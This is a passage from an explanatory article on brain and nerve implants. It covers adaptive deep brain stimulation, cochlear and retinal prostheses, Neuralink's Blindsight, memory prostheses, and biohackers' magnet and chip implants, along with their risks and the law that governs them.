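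Conventional stimulators run continuously at a fixed strength, while newer adaptive ones also record the electrical activity of the cells around the electrode. The doctor sets thresholds for this activity and a minimum and maximum strength for the stimulation. Medtronic's version then adjusts the strength within those limits, and one mode does this within milliseconds.

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports a trial with 68 patients who were already stable on continuous stimulation. They kept diaries of the hours in which their symptoms were under control without troublesome involuntary movements. Participants met the goal if they lost less than two of these hours a day on adaptive stimulation compared with continuous stimulation. The goal was met by 91 percent in the mode with two thresholds and 79 percent in the mode with one. The single-threshold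 mode used 15 percent less electrical energy than continuous stimulation.

These tests check whether the new method is nearly as good as the old one, and the researchers chose the two-hour limit only afterward. An exploratory analysis suggested that the two-threshold mode gave patients more good hours. An earlier, smaller study found clearer benefits for symptoms and quality of life. NIH's *Personalized deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2024) cautioned that larger groups would have to confirm those benefits, and the larger trial has only partly done so.

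Spinal cord stimulation for paralysis relies on circuits that survive the injury. Many injuries leave some nerve fibres intact, but too few to move the legs. Surgeons lay a strip of electrodes over the cord below the injury, where the current excites incoming sensory fibres. This makes the neurons that drive the leg muscles easier to activate, so weak commands from the brain can have an effect. Timing the pulses to the phases of a step can help further.

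In 2023 a Swiss team led by Grégoire Courtine and Jocelyne Bloch combined reading and writing in this way for Gert-Jan Oskam, a Dutchman who had injured his spinal cord in a cycling accident. Implants over his motor cortex detected his attempts to move his legs, and a computer turned these into patterns of spinal stimulation that let him walk and climb stairs. Only small trials have tested spinal implants for walking, although doctors routinely use similar hardware against chronic pain. Musk hopes Neuralink will also help paralysed people walk, but nobody has yet walked again with its implant, and he has not explained how it would connect to the limbs, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*.

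### Sound by position

Cochlear implants carry far more information than any of these devices. NHS England's *National Registry of Hearing Implants (NRHI)* calls them "the world's most successful neuro-prosthesis". They work because the ear uses a simple code that engineers understand. In the cochlea, a coiled tube in the inner ear, high notes excite the nerve fibres near the entrance and low notes excite those further in, so the brain infers pitch partly from which fibres are active.

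In a cochlear implant, an external processor splits the sound from a microphone into frequency bands and measures how loud each band is, many times a second. The implant then sends pulses to the electrode at the matching position in the cochlea, and the auditory nerve carries the signal to the brain. A high-pitched "s" mainly activates electrodes near the entrance of the cochlea, and a low hum mainly activates those further in.

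A cochlear implant produces a rough copy of normal hearing. It has at most about two dozen electrodes to replace several thousand sensory cells, and the areas that neighbouring electrodes stimulate overlap because current spreads through the fluid in the cochlea. Speech in a quiet room still comes through well, since a few frequency bands are enough to make it intelligible. Music and conversation in noisy restaurants are much harder to follow. The brain does part of the decoding, and NIDCD, the US government's institute for research on deafness, says that users need time to learn or relearn how to hear.

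By December 2019, manufacturers had registered about 736,900 implanted cochlear devices worldwide, according to NIDCD. ASHA's *Cochlear Implants* puts the total at about 1 million. Some people have an implant in each ear, so there are fewer users than devices. The United Kingdom has about 25,000 users and 1,500 new procedures a year.

### Letters on a damaged retina

Sight is harder, because an image contains many points at once. The most successful attempt so far treats geographic atrophy, a late stage of age-related macular degeneration. The disease destroys the light-sensitive cells at the centre of the retina but largely spares the nerve cells that process their signals.

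PRIMA, from the American company Science Corporation, replaces the lost light-sensitive cells. A surgeon implants a chip 2 millimetres square under the retina. A camera in a pair of glasses films the scene, and a projector sends the image to the chip in near-infrared light. Each of the chip's 378 pixels converts the light into current that stimulates the bipolar cells, which normally receive signals from the light-sensitive cells. The same light powers the chip, so it needs no cable.

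Argus II, an older implant whose maker later stopped supporting it, shows why it matters where the signal enters the visual system. Its 60 electrodes stimulated the retina's output cells directly, so the signal skipped the retina's normal processing. The current also excited fibres from cells elsewhere in the retina, so the position of each electrode matched less closely where the user saw light. In published tests, some Argus II users could identify large letters, though PRIMA's users read much better. Frank Brodie, Science Corporation's medical director for PRIMA, was too harsh when he told Retinal Physician that Argus II users saw spots of light and could not distinguish letters of any size.

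*Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports PRIMA's main trial, in which 38 people received the implant. The researchers could test 32 of them after a year, and 26 of those (81 percent) had improved by at least 10 letters on an eye chart. If all six missing participants counted as failures, the share would be 68 percent. The average gain was 25.5 letters. Nineteen participants had a total of 26 serious adverse events, most of them within two months of surgery. Nearly all of these early events resolved within another two months.

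Everyone in the trial received the implant and knew it. The glasses can also enlarge the picture and raise its contrast, which might help some patients even without the chip. A comparison group using ordinary electronic magnifiers would therefore have been valuable. Nitish Mehta, an eye specialist not involved in the study, told Retinal Physician that the benefits seem to outweigh the risks in the right patient. He also said that the area of damage grew more in the treated eyes than in the untreated ones.

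Participants' vision with the implant averaged about 20/400, meaning they had to be 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight can see from 400. The size of the chip's pixels explains this figure. One degree of the visual field covers roughly 0.3 millimetres of retina, so a pixel 0.1 millimetres wide covers a third of a degree, or 20 arcminutes, which is 20 times the 1 arcminute that normal sight can resolve. With zoom, some participants could read much smaller print, but they saw less of the page at a time.

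Science Corp. announced in July 2026 that PRIMA could go on sale in 30 European countries and that the first commercial operation would follow in Germany. Stan (2026) reports in *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant* that the company will seek American approval through a route for devices that treat small groups of patients.

### What has Blindsight done so far?

People who have lost their eyes or optic nerves cannot use a retinal implant. For them, an implant would have to stimulate the visual cortex, at the back of the brain, where an electrical pulse can make a person see a spot of light called a phosphene. Neuralink intends to do this with a device called Blindsight. A camera would send images to electrodes in the cortex, including some inside its folds. Those electrodes could cover more of the field of vision, because much of the brain's map of that field lies inside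 a fold.

Nobody has publicly reported putting Blindsight in a person, and the published evidence comes from monkeys. At a conference in June 2025, the Neuralink engineer Joseph O'Doherty said a monkey had moved its eyes towards a spot the implant was meant to make it see at least two thirds of the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Neuralink device helps monkey see something that's not there* (2025). The monkey evidently noticed something in roughly the right place. Recognising a face or a doorway would take many such spots in a stable arrangement.

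Musk said in March 2025 that the first human operation to implant Neuralink's Blindsight would happen that year, but it did not. In January 2026 the company said it was ready, subject to regulatory approval. Its list of clinical trials still had no Blindsight study on 30 October, according to Clubic. In early December Musk wrote that the first implant was coming "soon", but he gave no date and named no patient, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026). The FDA granted Blindsight "breakthrough" status in 2024, which speeds up the agency's review but does not show that the device is safe or effective, according to IBTimes UK's *'Superhuman Capabilities'*. Neuralink also keeps a registry of interested patients, which is not a trial.

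Other groups have already implanted devices in the visual cortex of blind people. *The Next Frontier for Brain Implants Is Artificial Vision* (Mullin, 2024) describes a user called Bussard, who sees people and objects as white and iridescent dots, like "blips on a radar screen". A Spanish university implanted a similar system in four people. Six more people received an implant called Orion in 2018 and 2019. *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics* (Koff, 2026) reports that Orion remained safe over six years and measurably helped users.

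Information Age reported that Musk told followers to expect "Atari graphics" at first but eventually vision better than natural sight, extending to infrared and radar. Better electrodes may not be enough for that. According to a 2024 University of Washington study covered by the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, stimulating the cortex through an electrode does not produce anything like a pixel. Cells there respond to features such as the edges of objects, and a current activates many of them at once. More electrodes would add more overlapping blobs, and the picture might not become proportionately sharper. Cameras can already detect infrared, so the hard part is getting a detailed picture of any kind into the brain.

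Musk also says Blindsight could let people who were born blind see for the first time. This is the least certain of his claims, because the visual cortex of someone who has never seen develops without visual input and partly takes on other functions, such as processing sound and touch.

### Artificial touch

The somatosensory cortex contains a map of the body. When a current stimulates the part that represents a fingertip, a person with a spinal cord injury can feel something in that fingertip even though it is numb. Researchers hope to connect such stimulation to sensors in a robotic hand. *Regaining the senses of touch and movement* (de Lafuente, 2018) explains that even picking up a cup of coffee depends on feeling its surface and knowing where the arm is.

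*Proprioceptive and cutaneous sensations in humans elicited by intracortical microstimulation* (Armenta Salas, Bashford and colleagues, 2018) reports that electrical stimulation inside the brain's cortex produced skin sensations and feelings of movement in a participant with paralysed arms and legs. Some electrodes caused a sensation on the skin at low current and a feeling of arm movement at higher current, probably because the stronger current reached cells with a different function.

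The speed of the pulses also affects what the user feels. Hughes, Flesher and colleagues (2021), in *Perception of microstimulation frequency in human somatosensory cortex*, tested two people with spinal cord injuries. Stronger pulses and longer trains felt more intense on every electrode tested, but faster pulses felt more intense on some electrodes and less intense on others. An engineer therefore can't use one rule to translate pressure into pulses, and has to calibrate each electrode by asking what the user feels.

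Stimulation can keep producing sensations for years. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* summarises a study in which researchers followed five participants for 2 to 10 years and delivered more than 170 million pulses in all. On 53 occasions a sensation continued after the stimulation stopped, usually for less than 10 seconds and once for about nine and a half minutes. None of these sensations was painful. The current participants needed to feel anything rose by an average of 3.67 microamperes a year, but the participant with the oldest implant could still feel touch through it after a decade.

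The stimulation took place in supervised sessions and totaled 623 hours over 27 implant-years, or less than half an hour a week per person. A prosthetic hand in daily use would stimulate the brain for far longer, and no one knows whether that would be safe.

### Can an implant improve memory?

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, is essential for forming new memories of events. Robert Hampson, Dong Song and colleagues have developed a prosthesis that imitates part of its signalling. The prosthesis calculates its pulses from the activity of the patient's neurons, whereas ordinary deep brain stimulation repeats a fixed pattern. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* describes the aim as converting the signals that enter a damaged region into those that should leave it.

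The method uses two neighbouring parts of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1. CA3 sends signals to CA1. Researchers record both while a patient memorises pictures, then fit a mathematical model that predicts from CA3 activity when CA1 neurons will fire. In later trials, the system reads CA3, calculates the pattern that should follow and delivers it to CA1 as electrical pulses. The researchers do not need to know what the pattern means, which avoids much of the difficulty of writing information into the brain.

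The first human trial, published in 2018, involved eight people who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their epileptic seizures. They looked at a picture, waited, and then tried to pick it out from several. Stimulation while they viewed the picture improved their performance by about 35 percent, according to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*. High-frequency stimulation that ignores the hippocampus's ongoing activity often makes memory worse, according to the same review. So the pattern of stimulation seems to matter, but eight people are too few to show how general the benefit is.

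A 2022 follow-up, *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory*, compared patients with and without a history of head injury. Those with such a history gained more, as did those whose memory was already impaired. In 2024 the group tried to strengthen memory for particular kinds of picture, such as animals or tools, using a fixed stimulation pattern for each. Among 14 patients, stimulation significantly changed performance in about a fifth of the patient-category combinations, and roughly a third of those changes were for the worse. This result is much less impressive than the 35 percent that people usually quote.

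The experiments all took place in hospital. Impaired patients gained more, which suggests that a healthy person might benefit little. *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls memory devices "still largely exploratory", partly because scientists do not fully understand how human memory works.

### Facts, skills and thoughts

Implants can now produce crude sensations, change brain rhythms and help memory to some extent. Nobody has used one to give a person a new fact, a skill or a chosen thought. The memory prosthesis may help a patient remember a picture, but the patient still has to look at it first.

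The closest experiments to writing a memory were done in rodents. Researchers tagged the hippocampal neurons that were active while an animal explored a harmless place. When they later reactivated those cells with light and gave the animal a shock, it learned to fear the harmless place. This required genetically modifying the neurons, and it attached fear to a place the animal had already explored. According to *Decoding Naturalistic Episodic Memory with Artificial Intelligence and Brain‐Machine Interface*, it is unclear whether even precisely timed sequences of activity could recreate the richness of a natural memory.

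Sending a fact would be harder still. To teach Inga that the museum is on 53rd Street, an implant would have to connect that address with what she already knows about museums, streets and New York, which her brain has stored in its own way. A pattern copied from another person's brain would probably mean nothing in hers. A skill such as playing the violin depends on the strength of a vast number of connections between neurons. Practice changes these connections gradually, whereas a pulse from an implant makes cells fire for a moment. Surgeons who stimulate the temporal lobe of an awake patient sometimes evoke a remembered scene or a snatch of music, but they cannot choose what the patient experiences.

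An implant can still deliver facts through the sense it serves. Many cochlear implants can stream a phone call straight to the auditory nerve, without any sound in the room. The user has to listen to the caller's words and understand them, at the speed of speech.

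## What have biohackers learned by experimenting on themselves?

Most of the people with implants described above were patients. A smaller group has put devices into healthy bodies, usually their own, to find out what would happen. A few were researchers who worked with surgeons and ethics committees, so they are biohackers only in a loose sense. Others used piercing studios or their own kitchens. These experimenters have shown that a person can live with a small implant for years and learn to use an unfamiliar signal, but none has shown that an implant made a healthy person think better.

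### Kevin Warwick's chip and nerve array

On 24 August 1998 a doctor implanted a capsule 22 millimetres long and 4 millimetres wide in Kevin Warwick's upper left arm and closed the cut with a couple of stitches. The capsule held a radio-frequency identification (RFID) chip, which transmits a number to a nearby reader. In *Upgrading Humans via Implants*, Warwick calls it the first such implant. At the University of Reading the chip opened doors, switched on lights and triggered the greeting "Hello Professor Warwick". He chose the upper arm partly because he could wave it if the signal was weak. According to Scientific American, he used the chip for nine days.

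In March 2002, surgeons in Oxford put Warwick's second implant into the median nerve of his left arm. It was a Utah array, the type of chip Casey Harrell has in his brain, with 100 electrodes and wires that ran under the skin to a connector on the outside of Warwick's forearm. *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems* (Warwick, Gasson and colleagues, 2003) describes how he controlled an artificial hand in Reading from New York. Sensors on the hand sent back signals about force and slipping, which let him grip an object with suitable force while blindfolded.

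Another experiment gave Warwick a sense that humans lack. Ultrasonic sensors on a baseball cap measured the distance to nearby objects, and the array stimulated his nerve faster as an object came closer, reaching its maximum rate at 30 centimetres. Blindfolded, he walked slowly through a cluttered laboratory without trouble. When someone moved an object towards him quickly, it frightened him. He says he needed only five or six minutes to learn the new sense, but he had already spent several weeks learning to recognise the pulses.

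The array stayed in Warwick's arm for 96 days, until the connector wore out. He and his colleagues found no infection and no measurable lasting damage. These findings were useful because nobody had yet put such an array in a human brain, but they came from only one person.

Warwick's link with his wife, Irena, lasted an afternoon. Selim and Drinkell (2002) report in *The Bionic Connection* that three wires entered her arm through needle-sized holes. When she moved her fingers, a computer detected the nerve signals and sent a message over the internet to a second computer, which stimulated Warwick's nerve. He felt something like a mild electric shock. When he lifted his finger, Irena felt as if lightning had run down her palm, according to Collins, a New Zealand journalist.

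*Thought communication and control* (Warwick, Gasson and colleagues, 2004) presents this experiment as a first step towards thought communication. That seems generous, because the electrodes picked up activity in the nerves of an arm, and each pulse conveyed only that a movement had taken place. A buzzer on the wrist could have conveyed the same information. John Chapin, a neuroscientist who had controlled the movements of rats through brain implants, told Selim and Drinkell that sending thoughts was "effectively impossible" because abstract thought involves so much of the brain. Warwick replied that nobody could know that.

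### Phil Kennedy's electrodes in his own brain

The American neurologist Phil Kennedy was among Warwick's defenders. He argued that in so new a field "any observation is important, especially on a human". By then, Kennedy had implanted electrodes in the brains of five patients, one of whom, paralysed by a stroke, had learned to move a cursor.

Kennedy wanted to decode speech, but his patients could not speak, so he could not check whether a burst of brain activity corresponded to the sound he had asked for or to something else. A healthy volunteer could say a sound aloud, then imagine saying it, and report which was which. The FDA no longer allowed him to implant his electrodes in new patients, and in June 2014 he paid a surgeon in Belize to put them in his own brain. The operation took more than 11 hours. His brain swelled afterwards, and he had difficulty speaking for a time. He recovered,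 and in a second operation some months later the surgeon added the electronics that transmitted the signals.

Back in his laboratory in Georgia, Kennedy recorded from 65 of his own neurons while he spoke or imagined simple sounds. He reported that particular combinations fired for particular sounds, whether spoken or imagined. But the wound over the implant would not close, and after a few weeks of recording he had doctors take out most of the hardware. The experiment had put his speech at risk and produced a small set of data from one brain.

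His reasoning was sound, since a decoder needs examples whose meaning is known. Later trials got these examples more safely by having patients such as Harrell try to say sentences shown on a screen. Harrell also had a medical reason to accept the risk.

### Colours as sound and earthquakes as vibration

Neil Harbisson, an artist born without colour vision, wears an antenna with a small camera that hangs over his forehead. Warwick (2016) explains in *Transhumanism* that the device translates the frequency of light into the frequency of sound. Hue determines pitch, and saturation (how vivid the colour is) determines volume. At first Harbisson wore the device on his head and memorised which note stood for which colour. Later he had it fixed to his skull, which conducts the vibrations to his inner ear.

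Warwick writes that the software lets Harbisson perceive up to 360 hues, but that is the number of notes the device can play, and he may not be able to tell them all apart. His scale divides an octave into 360 steps, so neighbouring notes differ in frequency by about 0.2 percent. Trained listeners can barely hear that difference in good conditions, and most people could not hear it in a noisy street. Measuring how many hues he can distinguish would require showing him coloured cards in random order and counting his mistakes. The Conversation credits him with "a very high degree of colour discrimination" but cites no such test. Still, he has used the device for many years and may well recognise common colours without effort by now.

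The dancer Moon Ribas had an implant that vibrated when an earthquake happened somewhere in the world, and she used it in performances. The implant received data from seismometers over the internet, as a phone could. The Conversation calls it a seismic sensor in her elbow, but it did not detect ground movement itself.

Both devices use a sense that already works, hearing in one case and touch in the other, so neither has to imitate the brain's own code, which is the problem that limits Blindsight. But they add no capacity to that sense. A colour heard as a loud sound can drown out a conversation, and vibrations in the arm can convey only what touch can detect.

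### How a magnet in a fingertip works

The classic grinder implant is a coated magnet a few millimetres wide in the pad of a finger. A magnetic field exerts a force on the magnet and twists it towards alignment with the field. Near a device that runs on alternating current, the field reverses direction many times a second, so the magnet vibrates and stimulates the touch receptors around it. The wearer feels movement under the skin, with no change to the nerves themselves.

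In a radio report by The World (2013), a woman moved her finger around a running microwave oven. The sensation was very strong at one side, faded over the middle and became strong again at the other side. Microwave ovens work well for this demonstration because they contain a large transformer. A lamp cord is much harder to feel because its two wires carry equal currents in opposite directions, so their fields almost cancel. Frequency also matters. According to Warwick, fingertips are most sensitive to vibrations of 200 to 300 hertz, well above the 50 or 60 hertz of mains electricity.

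An electrician who feels nothing from an implanted magnet cannot conclude that a wire is safe. The magnet responds to current, and a live wire carries almost none when nothing it powers is switched on, though touching it could still kill.

Warwick's group also used magnets to deliver other kinds of information. A coil around the finger made the magnet vibrate, and an external sensor controlled the coil. In one version, an ultrasonic rangefinder measured the distance to an obstacle and varied the frequency of the pulses with that distance, much as the baseball cap had done, but without nerve surgery.

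In *Sensory Enhancement, A Pilot Perceptual Study of Subdermal Magnetic Implants* (2014), Ian Harrison, a doctoral student of Warwick's with magnets in two fingers, compared seven people who had implanted magnets with seven who had similar magnets stuck to the skin. He used an adaptive procedure, which sets the strength of each signal based on the person's earlier answers, to find the weakest signal they could detect. The people with implants needed significantly less force to detect a signal, but they were no better at telling one frequency from another.

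The second result matters more for anyone who wants to send information into the body. If frequency is the code, a person who can distinguish more frequencies can receive more information, and the operation gave no advantage in distinguishing them. The difference in sensitivity matters less because a stronger coil could make up for it. Harrison, whose research Nissan paid for, hoped the signals would warn drivers who were speeding or about to hit the car in front, but a vibrating steering wheel could do that too.

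The comparison is limited because it involved only fourteen people, all of whom knew whether they had a magnet inside their finger. People who already had implants had probably spent months paying attention to faint vibrations, so part of their advantage may have come from practice. Harrison, Warwick and Ruiz (2018), in *Subdermal Magnetic Implants*, again found that people with implants responded to much smaller currents in the coil. This is not independent confirmation, since the same group did the work using the same kinds of test.

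### How a chip works without a battery

An RFID implant contains a microchip and a small antenna but no battery. A reader passes an alternating current through a coil. While the implant is close, the coil's magnetic field induces a current in the antenna, which powers the chip. The chip sends data by varying how much energy it draws from the field, and the reader detects these variations. Near-field communication (NFC), which phones and payment terminals use, is a form of RFID with a range of a few centimetres.

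People can leave a chip in place for years because it has no battery to run down or leak. A common fear is that the chip will track its owner, but it has power only next to a reader, so it cannot report a position to a satellite or phone mast. It can still leave a record wherever its owner uses it, as a bank card does.

Implanted chips can store a web address, open a lock or make a payment. Elbio Nielsen, a businessman from Bilbao, has two in his hands and one in his wrist that he uses to pay in shops. In El Español's *La alemana Sandra tiene 35 chips en su cuerpo* (2026), he says people look at him as if he had stepped out of a UFO.

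A person with an implanted chip still depends on whoever runs the system that reads it. In 2018 a biohacker in New South Wales, Australia, who calls himself Meow-Meow, had an implant in his hand containing the chip from his public transport card. The transport agency cancelled the card. Sutton writes in *Superhuman. Should We Be Better Than We Are?* that Meow-Meow was fined for failing to produce a ticket, and that a judge later dismissed the charge because he had not been trying to avoid the fare.

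### Who gets implants, and why?

Nobody keeps a register of people with non-medical implants. Estimates usually run to tens of thousands worldwide, but sales figures are unreliable because some buyers never implant their chips and others collect them. Sandra Würthner, a 50-year-old German, has 35 implants, including magnets, chips, lights and temperature sensors. She told El Español that her implants are like other people's tattoos, and that each has a function or a meaning.

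Harrison surveyed 56 people with implanted magnets. Of the 55 who gave their age and sex, 48 were men and 32 were under 28. Nearly half of the respondents lived in the United States. Three quarters had a single magnet, most often in the left ring finger. Of the 50 people whose reasons he could classify, 60 percent wanted to sense magnetic fields, 16 percent did it out of interest or for fun, and 12 percent gave transhumanist reasons, hoping to go beyond human limits. Only one gave a practical purpose.

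Almost all of them agreed that they had understood the risks beforehand, but 32 of the 56 did not know what their magnet was made of. Ten had implanted the magnet themselves. Harrison points out that doctors may need to know the material quickly if the coating breaks.

Harrison also surveyed a wider public about implants. Of 394 people, 39 percent said they would be likely or certain to have a procedure that improved their senses, and another 25 percent were unsure. Among 44 first-year science and technology students, 52 percent were in favour. These figures probably overstate demand. Harrison recruited the larger group through social media, online forums and university mailing lists, and people interested in implants are more likely to answer questions about them. Respondents also didn't have to commit to a procedure. Nearly half said the risk would affect their decision a lot.

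### Weak currents through the skull

Some biohackers try to improve their thinking without an implant. In transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), two electrodes on the head pass a current of about 1 or 2 milliamperes for perhaps 20 minutes. A device can be built from a nine-volt battery and a few cheap parts, and companies sell finished headsets. The current is too weak to make neurons fire, but it slightly changes the voltage across their membranes, so they respond a little more or less readily to their usual inputs. Measurements in human cadavers suggest that the scalp and skull divert about three quarters of the current before it reaches the brain.

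The evidence of benefit for healthy people is weak. A 2015 review pooled studies of single sessions and found no reliable effect on thinking or memory, though other researchers objected to how it combined the data. Some experiments with repeated sessions and training do report gains, but small samples and differing methods make these hard to trust.

Brain stimulation may improve one ability while impairing another. In 2013 Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh, then at the University of Oxford, taught volunteers an artificial set of number symbols over six days. Stimulation over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, sped up learning but left people less able to use the symbols automatically. Someone at home who tested only how fast they learned would have missed that impairment. Stimulation over the prefrontal cortex had the opposite effect.

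In 2016 dozens of researchers signed an open letter to people who use electrical brain stimulation at home. They warned that the current affects more of the brain than the area under the electrode, that the same settings can affect two people differently, and that nobody knows what frequent use over years would do. A more immediate risk is that badly fitted electrodes can burn the skin.

Two trials published in 2024 tested the method as a treatment for depression, but neither result supports using it to become cleverer. In one trial, 174 patients used a real or sham device at home while staff supervised them by video. After ten weeks, about 45 percent of those with the real device were free of depression, compared with 22 percent of those with the sham. In the other trial, patients treated themselves without supervision, and the real treatment had no advantage over the sham.

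### Bryan Johnson's turn from brain implants to longevity

Bryan Johnson's career connects self-experimentation with concern about advanced AI. After selling his payments company Braintree for $800 million, he founded Kernel in 2016 and put his own money into it. He argued that people would have to improve their intelligence to keep up with artificial intelligence. Kernel first planned to build a memory prosthesis of the kind that Hampson and Song's group has tested in patients with epilepsy. Within about a year, the company gave up on implants and began to develop headsets that measure brain activity from outside the skull.

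In 2021 Johnson announced Blueprint, a programme to slow his own ageing, on which he reportedly spends $2 million a year. He follows a strict diet and sleep schedule, takes a long list of supplements and has his organs measured constantly. He says he has handed control of his body to an algorithm that looks after it better than he does. He argues that nobody can foresee what superintelligence will bring, so the only sensible goal is to stay alive until it comes, which he sums up as "Don't Die".

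Johnson's change of plan matters for the hope of merging with AI because he had the money and motive to develop a brain implant, yet concluded that it would take too long or cost too much for Kernel. His present aim requires no link between brain and machine. It rests on the assumption that advanced AI will be good for people who are still alive, which alignment researchers are unsure about.

Blueprint is hard to interpret as an experiment on ageing. Johnson changes many things at once, so he cannot trace an improvement in his blood tests to any one of them. Blood tests are also only a rough guide to how long someone will live. He sometimes reports failures. In 2023 he received plasma from his teenage son and stopped after detecting no benefit. After nearly five years, he also stopped taking rapamycin, a drug that extends the lives of mice, because he suspected it was causing skin infections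 and a faster resting pulse.

Johnson also reflects a change in what people mean by biohacking. RTP's *Biohacking* traces how the movement went from amateur biologists with garage laboratories in the 2000s to a market in diets, supplements and coaching. A few of those amateurs tried to edit their own genes. The best known is Josiah Zayner, who in 2017 stood before an audience and injected his arm with material meant to increase muscle growth. The injection had no visible effect, and he later regretted the stunt because he feared that imitators would get hurt.

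### What goes wrong?

Harrison reports that 80 percent of his respondents had suffered no negative effects from their magnets, but he counts the half who left the question blank as having had none. Of the 28 who answered, 11 (about 39 percent) described a problem. Most problems were minor, such as discomfort when lifting things, but one person's magnet had to be removed after its coating ruptured. The true rate of problems is probably between 20 and 39 percent, since people with nothing to report are more likely to skip such a question.

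A broken coating is serious because the usual magnets contain neodymium, iron and boron, which corrode in the body. The break can also go unnoticed. *“Healthy” Magnetic Implant Removed* (2007), published by the body modification site BME, describes how James Wisniewski took out an experimental fingertip magnet after more than eight months to check its condition. The magnet had disintegrated, although the finger had shown no sign of trouble.

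Larger devices with their own power supply are riskier. In 2013 Tim Cannon, a programmer from Pittsburgh, had a temperature sensor about the size of a pack of cards put under the skin of his forearm, without a doctor or an anaesthetic. It sent readings to his phone until he had it removed about three months later. Motherboard's *The Half Life of Body Hacking* compares his case with that of Pleij, who had medical professionals insert and remove his implant. Pleij still decided not to have another until about 500,000 people had used one successfully. Lepht Anonym, a British biohacker, had a combined Wi-Fi and storage device in one arm, which according to Sutton worked until the arm hit a taxi door. Complications then forced its removal.

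Magnets can also interfere with medical care. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners use fields of 1 to 3 teslas, at least 20 times as strong as those of the coils Harrison had worked with. He quotes a Swedish body modification artist, Chai, who went into a 3-tesla scanner with two magnets implanted. The small one in his finger spun and tingled. The larger one, in the back of his hand, pulled painfully towards the machine and left a bruise. Harrison advises people to have magnets removed before any scan. Würthner had a different kind of examination instead, which gave the doctors the information they needed, but some conditions have no good alternative to MRI.

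### How much can one person prove?

A weakness of self-experiments is that the person who hopes for a result also judges whether it happened. How much this matters depends on the effect. Suppose a woman claims that her magnet can detect a hidden transformer. A friend could toss a coin to decide whether to turn the transformer on or off, out of her sight and hearing, and ask her each time which it was. If she were only guessing, she would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten out of ten right. One person is enough to show that the sense exists, because the effect is immediate and can be repeated at will.

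The same method could test Harbisson's hues, but it fails for memory or ageing. A person who has learned a list cannot unlearn it for a second trial, and Johnson cannot live the same decade again without the supplements. Testing such claims requires groups of people, some of whom unknowingly receive a dummy treatment. A lone biohacker can therefore establish mostly sensory effects. A sample of one is least informative about the effects that would matter for keeping pace with AI, such as better reasoning.

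Failures are also easy to miss. Harrison distributed his survey of magnet users partly through online forums and the artists who implant the magnets. People who had their magnets removed and lost interest were less likely to see it.

Still, users learn things that a laboratory might never look for. One of Harrison's respondents, who repairs computers, had a customer whose laptop would not start. The customer thought the hard drive had stopped spinning, but the respondent held his hand over it, felt it turning at what seemed a normal speed, and skipped part of the usual diagnosis. Another could tell a car battery charger, which felt "chunky", from an electric motor, which felt "fuzzy". These reports are not measurements, but they suggest what researchers could measure. Wisniewski ran a better experiment than many when he removed a magnet that seemed healthy, because he checked for a failure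 he had no reason to suspect.

### Who may implant, and who may refuse

No US safety regulator reviews most of these devices before sale, according to Sutton, a law professor. The FDA approves products for treating or diagnosing illness. It approved an implantable chip for medical records on that basis in 2004, but it does not review chips that open doors. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could warn of a dangerous implant or negotiate a recall, though Sutton knows of no issue that would have involved it. Inserting the devices is mostly unregulated too, and she has seen people do it at conferences. Surgeons tend to refuse to implant them because no safety authority has approved them.

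The legal line may be less clear than her account suggests. American law also counts a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to affect the structure or any function of the body. A magnet sold as a new sense might meet that definition, while an implant sold as a door key would not. States also have their own rules on piercing and on practising medicine without a licence. Piercers generally cannot inject an anaesthetic, for example, which is one reason grinders' operations hurt.

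English law limits what a customer can consent to. In 2018 the Court of Appeal ruled that consent was no defence for a body modification artist known as Dr Evil, who had removed one customer's ear and another's nipple and split a third's tongue. He later went to prison. He had also implanted Harrison's magnets, but the charges did not involve magnets, and the judges treated ordinary piercing and tattooing as lawful. A small implant is closer to a piercing than to the loss of an ear, but the ruling did not settle whether a customer can consent to one.

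Other laws protect people who do not want a chip. Wisconsin banned compulsory implants in 2006, and more than ten American states now have similar laws, some of which apply only to employers. Legislators acted largely as a precaution, without evidence that companies were forcing chips on their staff. In 2017 a Wisconsin firm, Three Square Market, offered its employees chips for opening doors and buying snacks, and dozens accepted. The offer was legal because employees could refuse it.

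Employees may find it hard to refuse an implant that their boss plainly wants them to have. California's law treats it as coercion to make a job, promotion or other benefit depend on accepting one. Such a rule would matter far more for a device that affected performance at work. A door chip gives its owner no advantage over colleagues with a card, so employers have little reason to press anyone into having one.

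### Grinders in 2025 and 2026

The implant scene remains small and sociable. Around its tenth year, the annual meeting Grindfest in Tehachapi, California, drew an interface designer, an engineering student and a man whose false eye shone with a green laser. *DIY biohacker community gathers to compare implants as they seek cybernetic reality* (Smith, 2025) describes the May 2024 meeting. Anastasia Synn, a magician, holds a Guinness World Record with 52 implants. A chip above her heart plays her wedding video when she scans it with a phone. She can no longer have an MRI scan, which she regards as a sacrifice.

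Grinders have become more careful about materials. Jeffrey Tibbetts, a former nurse who co-founded Grindfest, works on better coatings and describes his role as reducing risk. Most participants now avoid implants with batteries, which may heat up or leak. Quinn Mooney, a student, is trying to build a small implant without its own power supply that would use vibrations to measure his diabetic father's blood glucose.

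Tibbetts also runs an implant clinic, Symbiont Labs, in Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán with its own business-friendly regulations. He says that some doctors there are interested in more invasive projects, and that Johnson showed interest in implants during a visit. The zone's future is uncertain because Honduras's Supreme Court ruled in September 2024 that the law that allowed it was unconstitutional.

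Grinders cannot get the implant they most want. "The thing everyone wants is Neuralink," Synn said, and she wished Musk would publish the design. The design alone would not be enough. A piercer can put a magnet in a fingertip in a few minutes, but placing threads in the motor cortex takes a neurosurgical team and Neuralink's robot, and the recipient would then need engineers to keep the decoder working.

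## Can a brain be linked to a computer without surgery?

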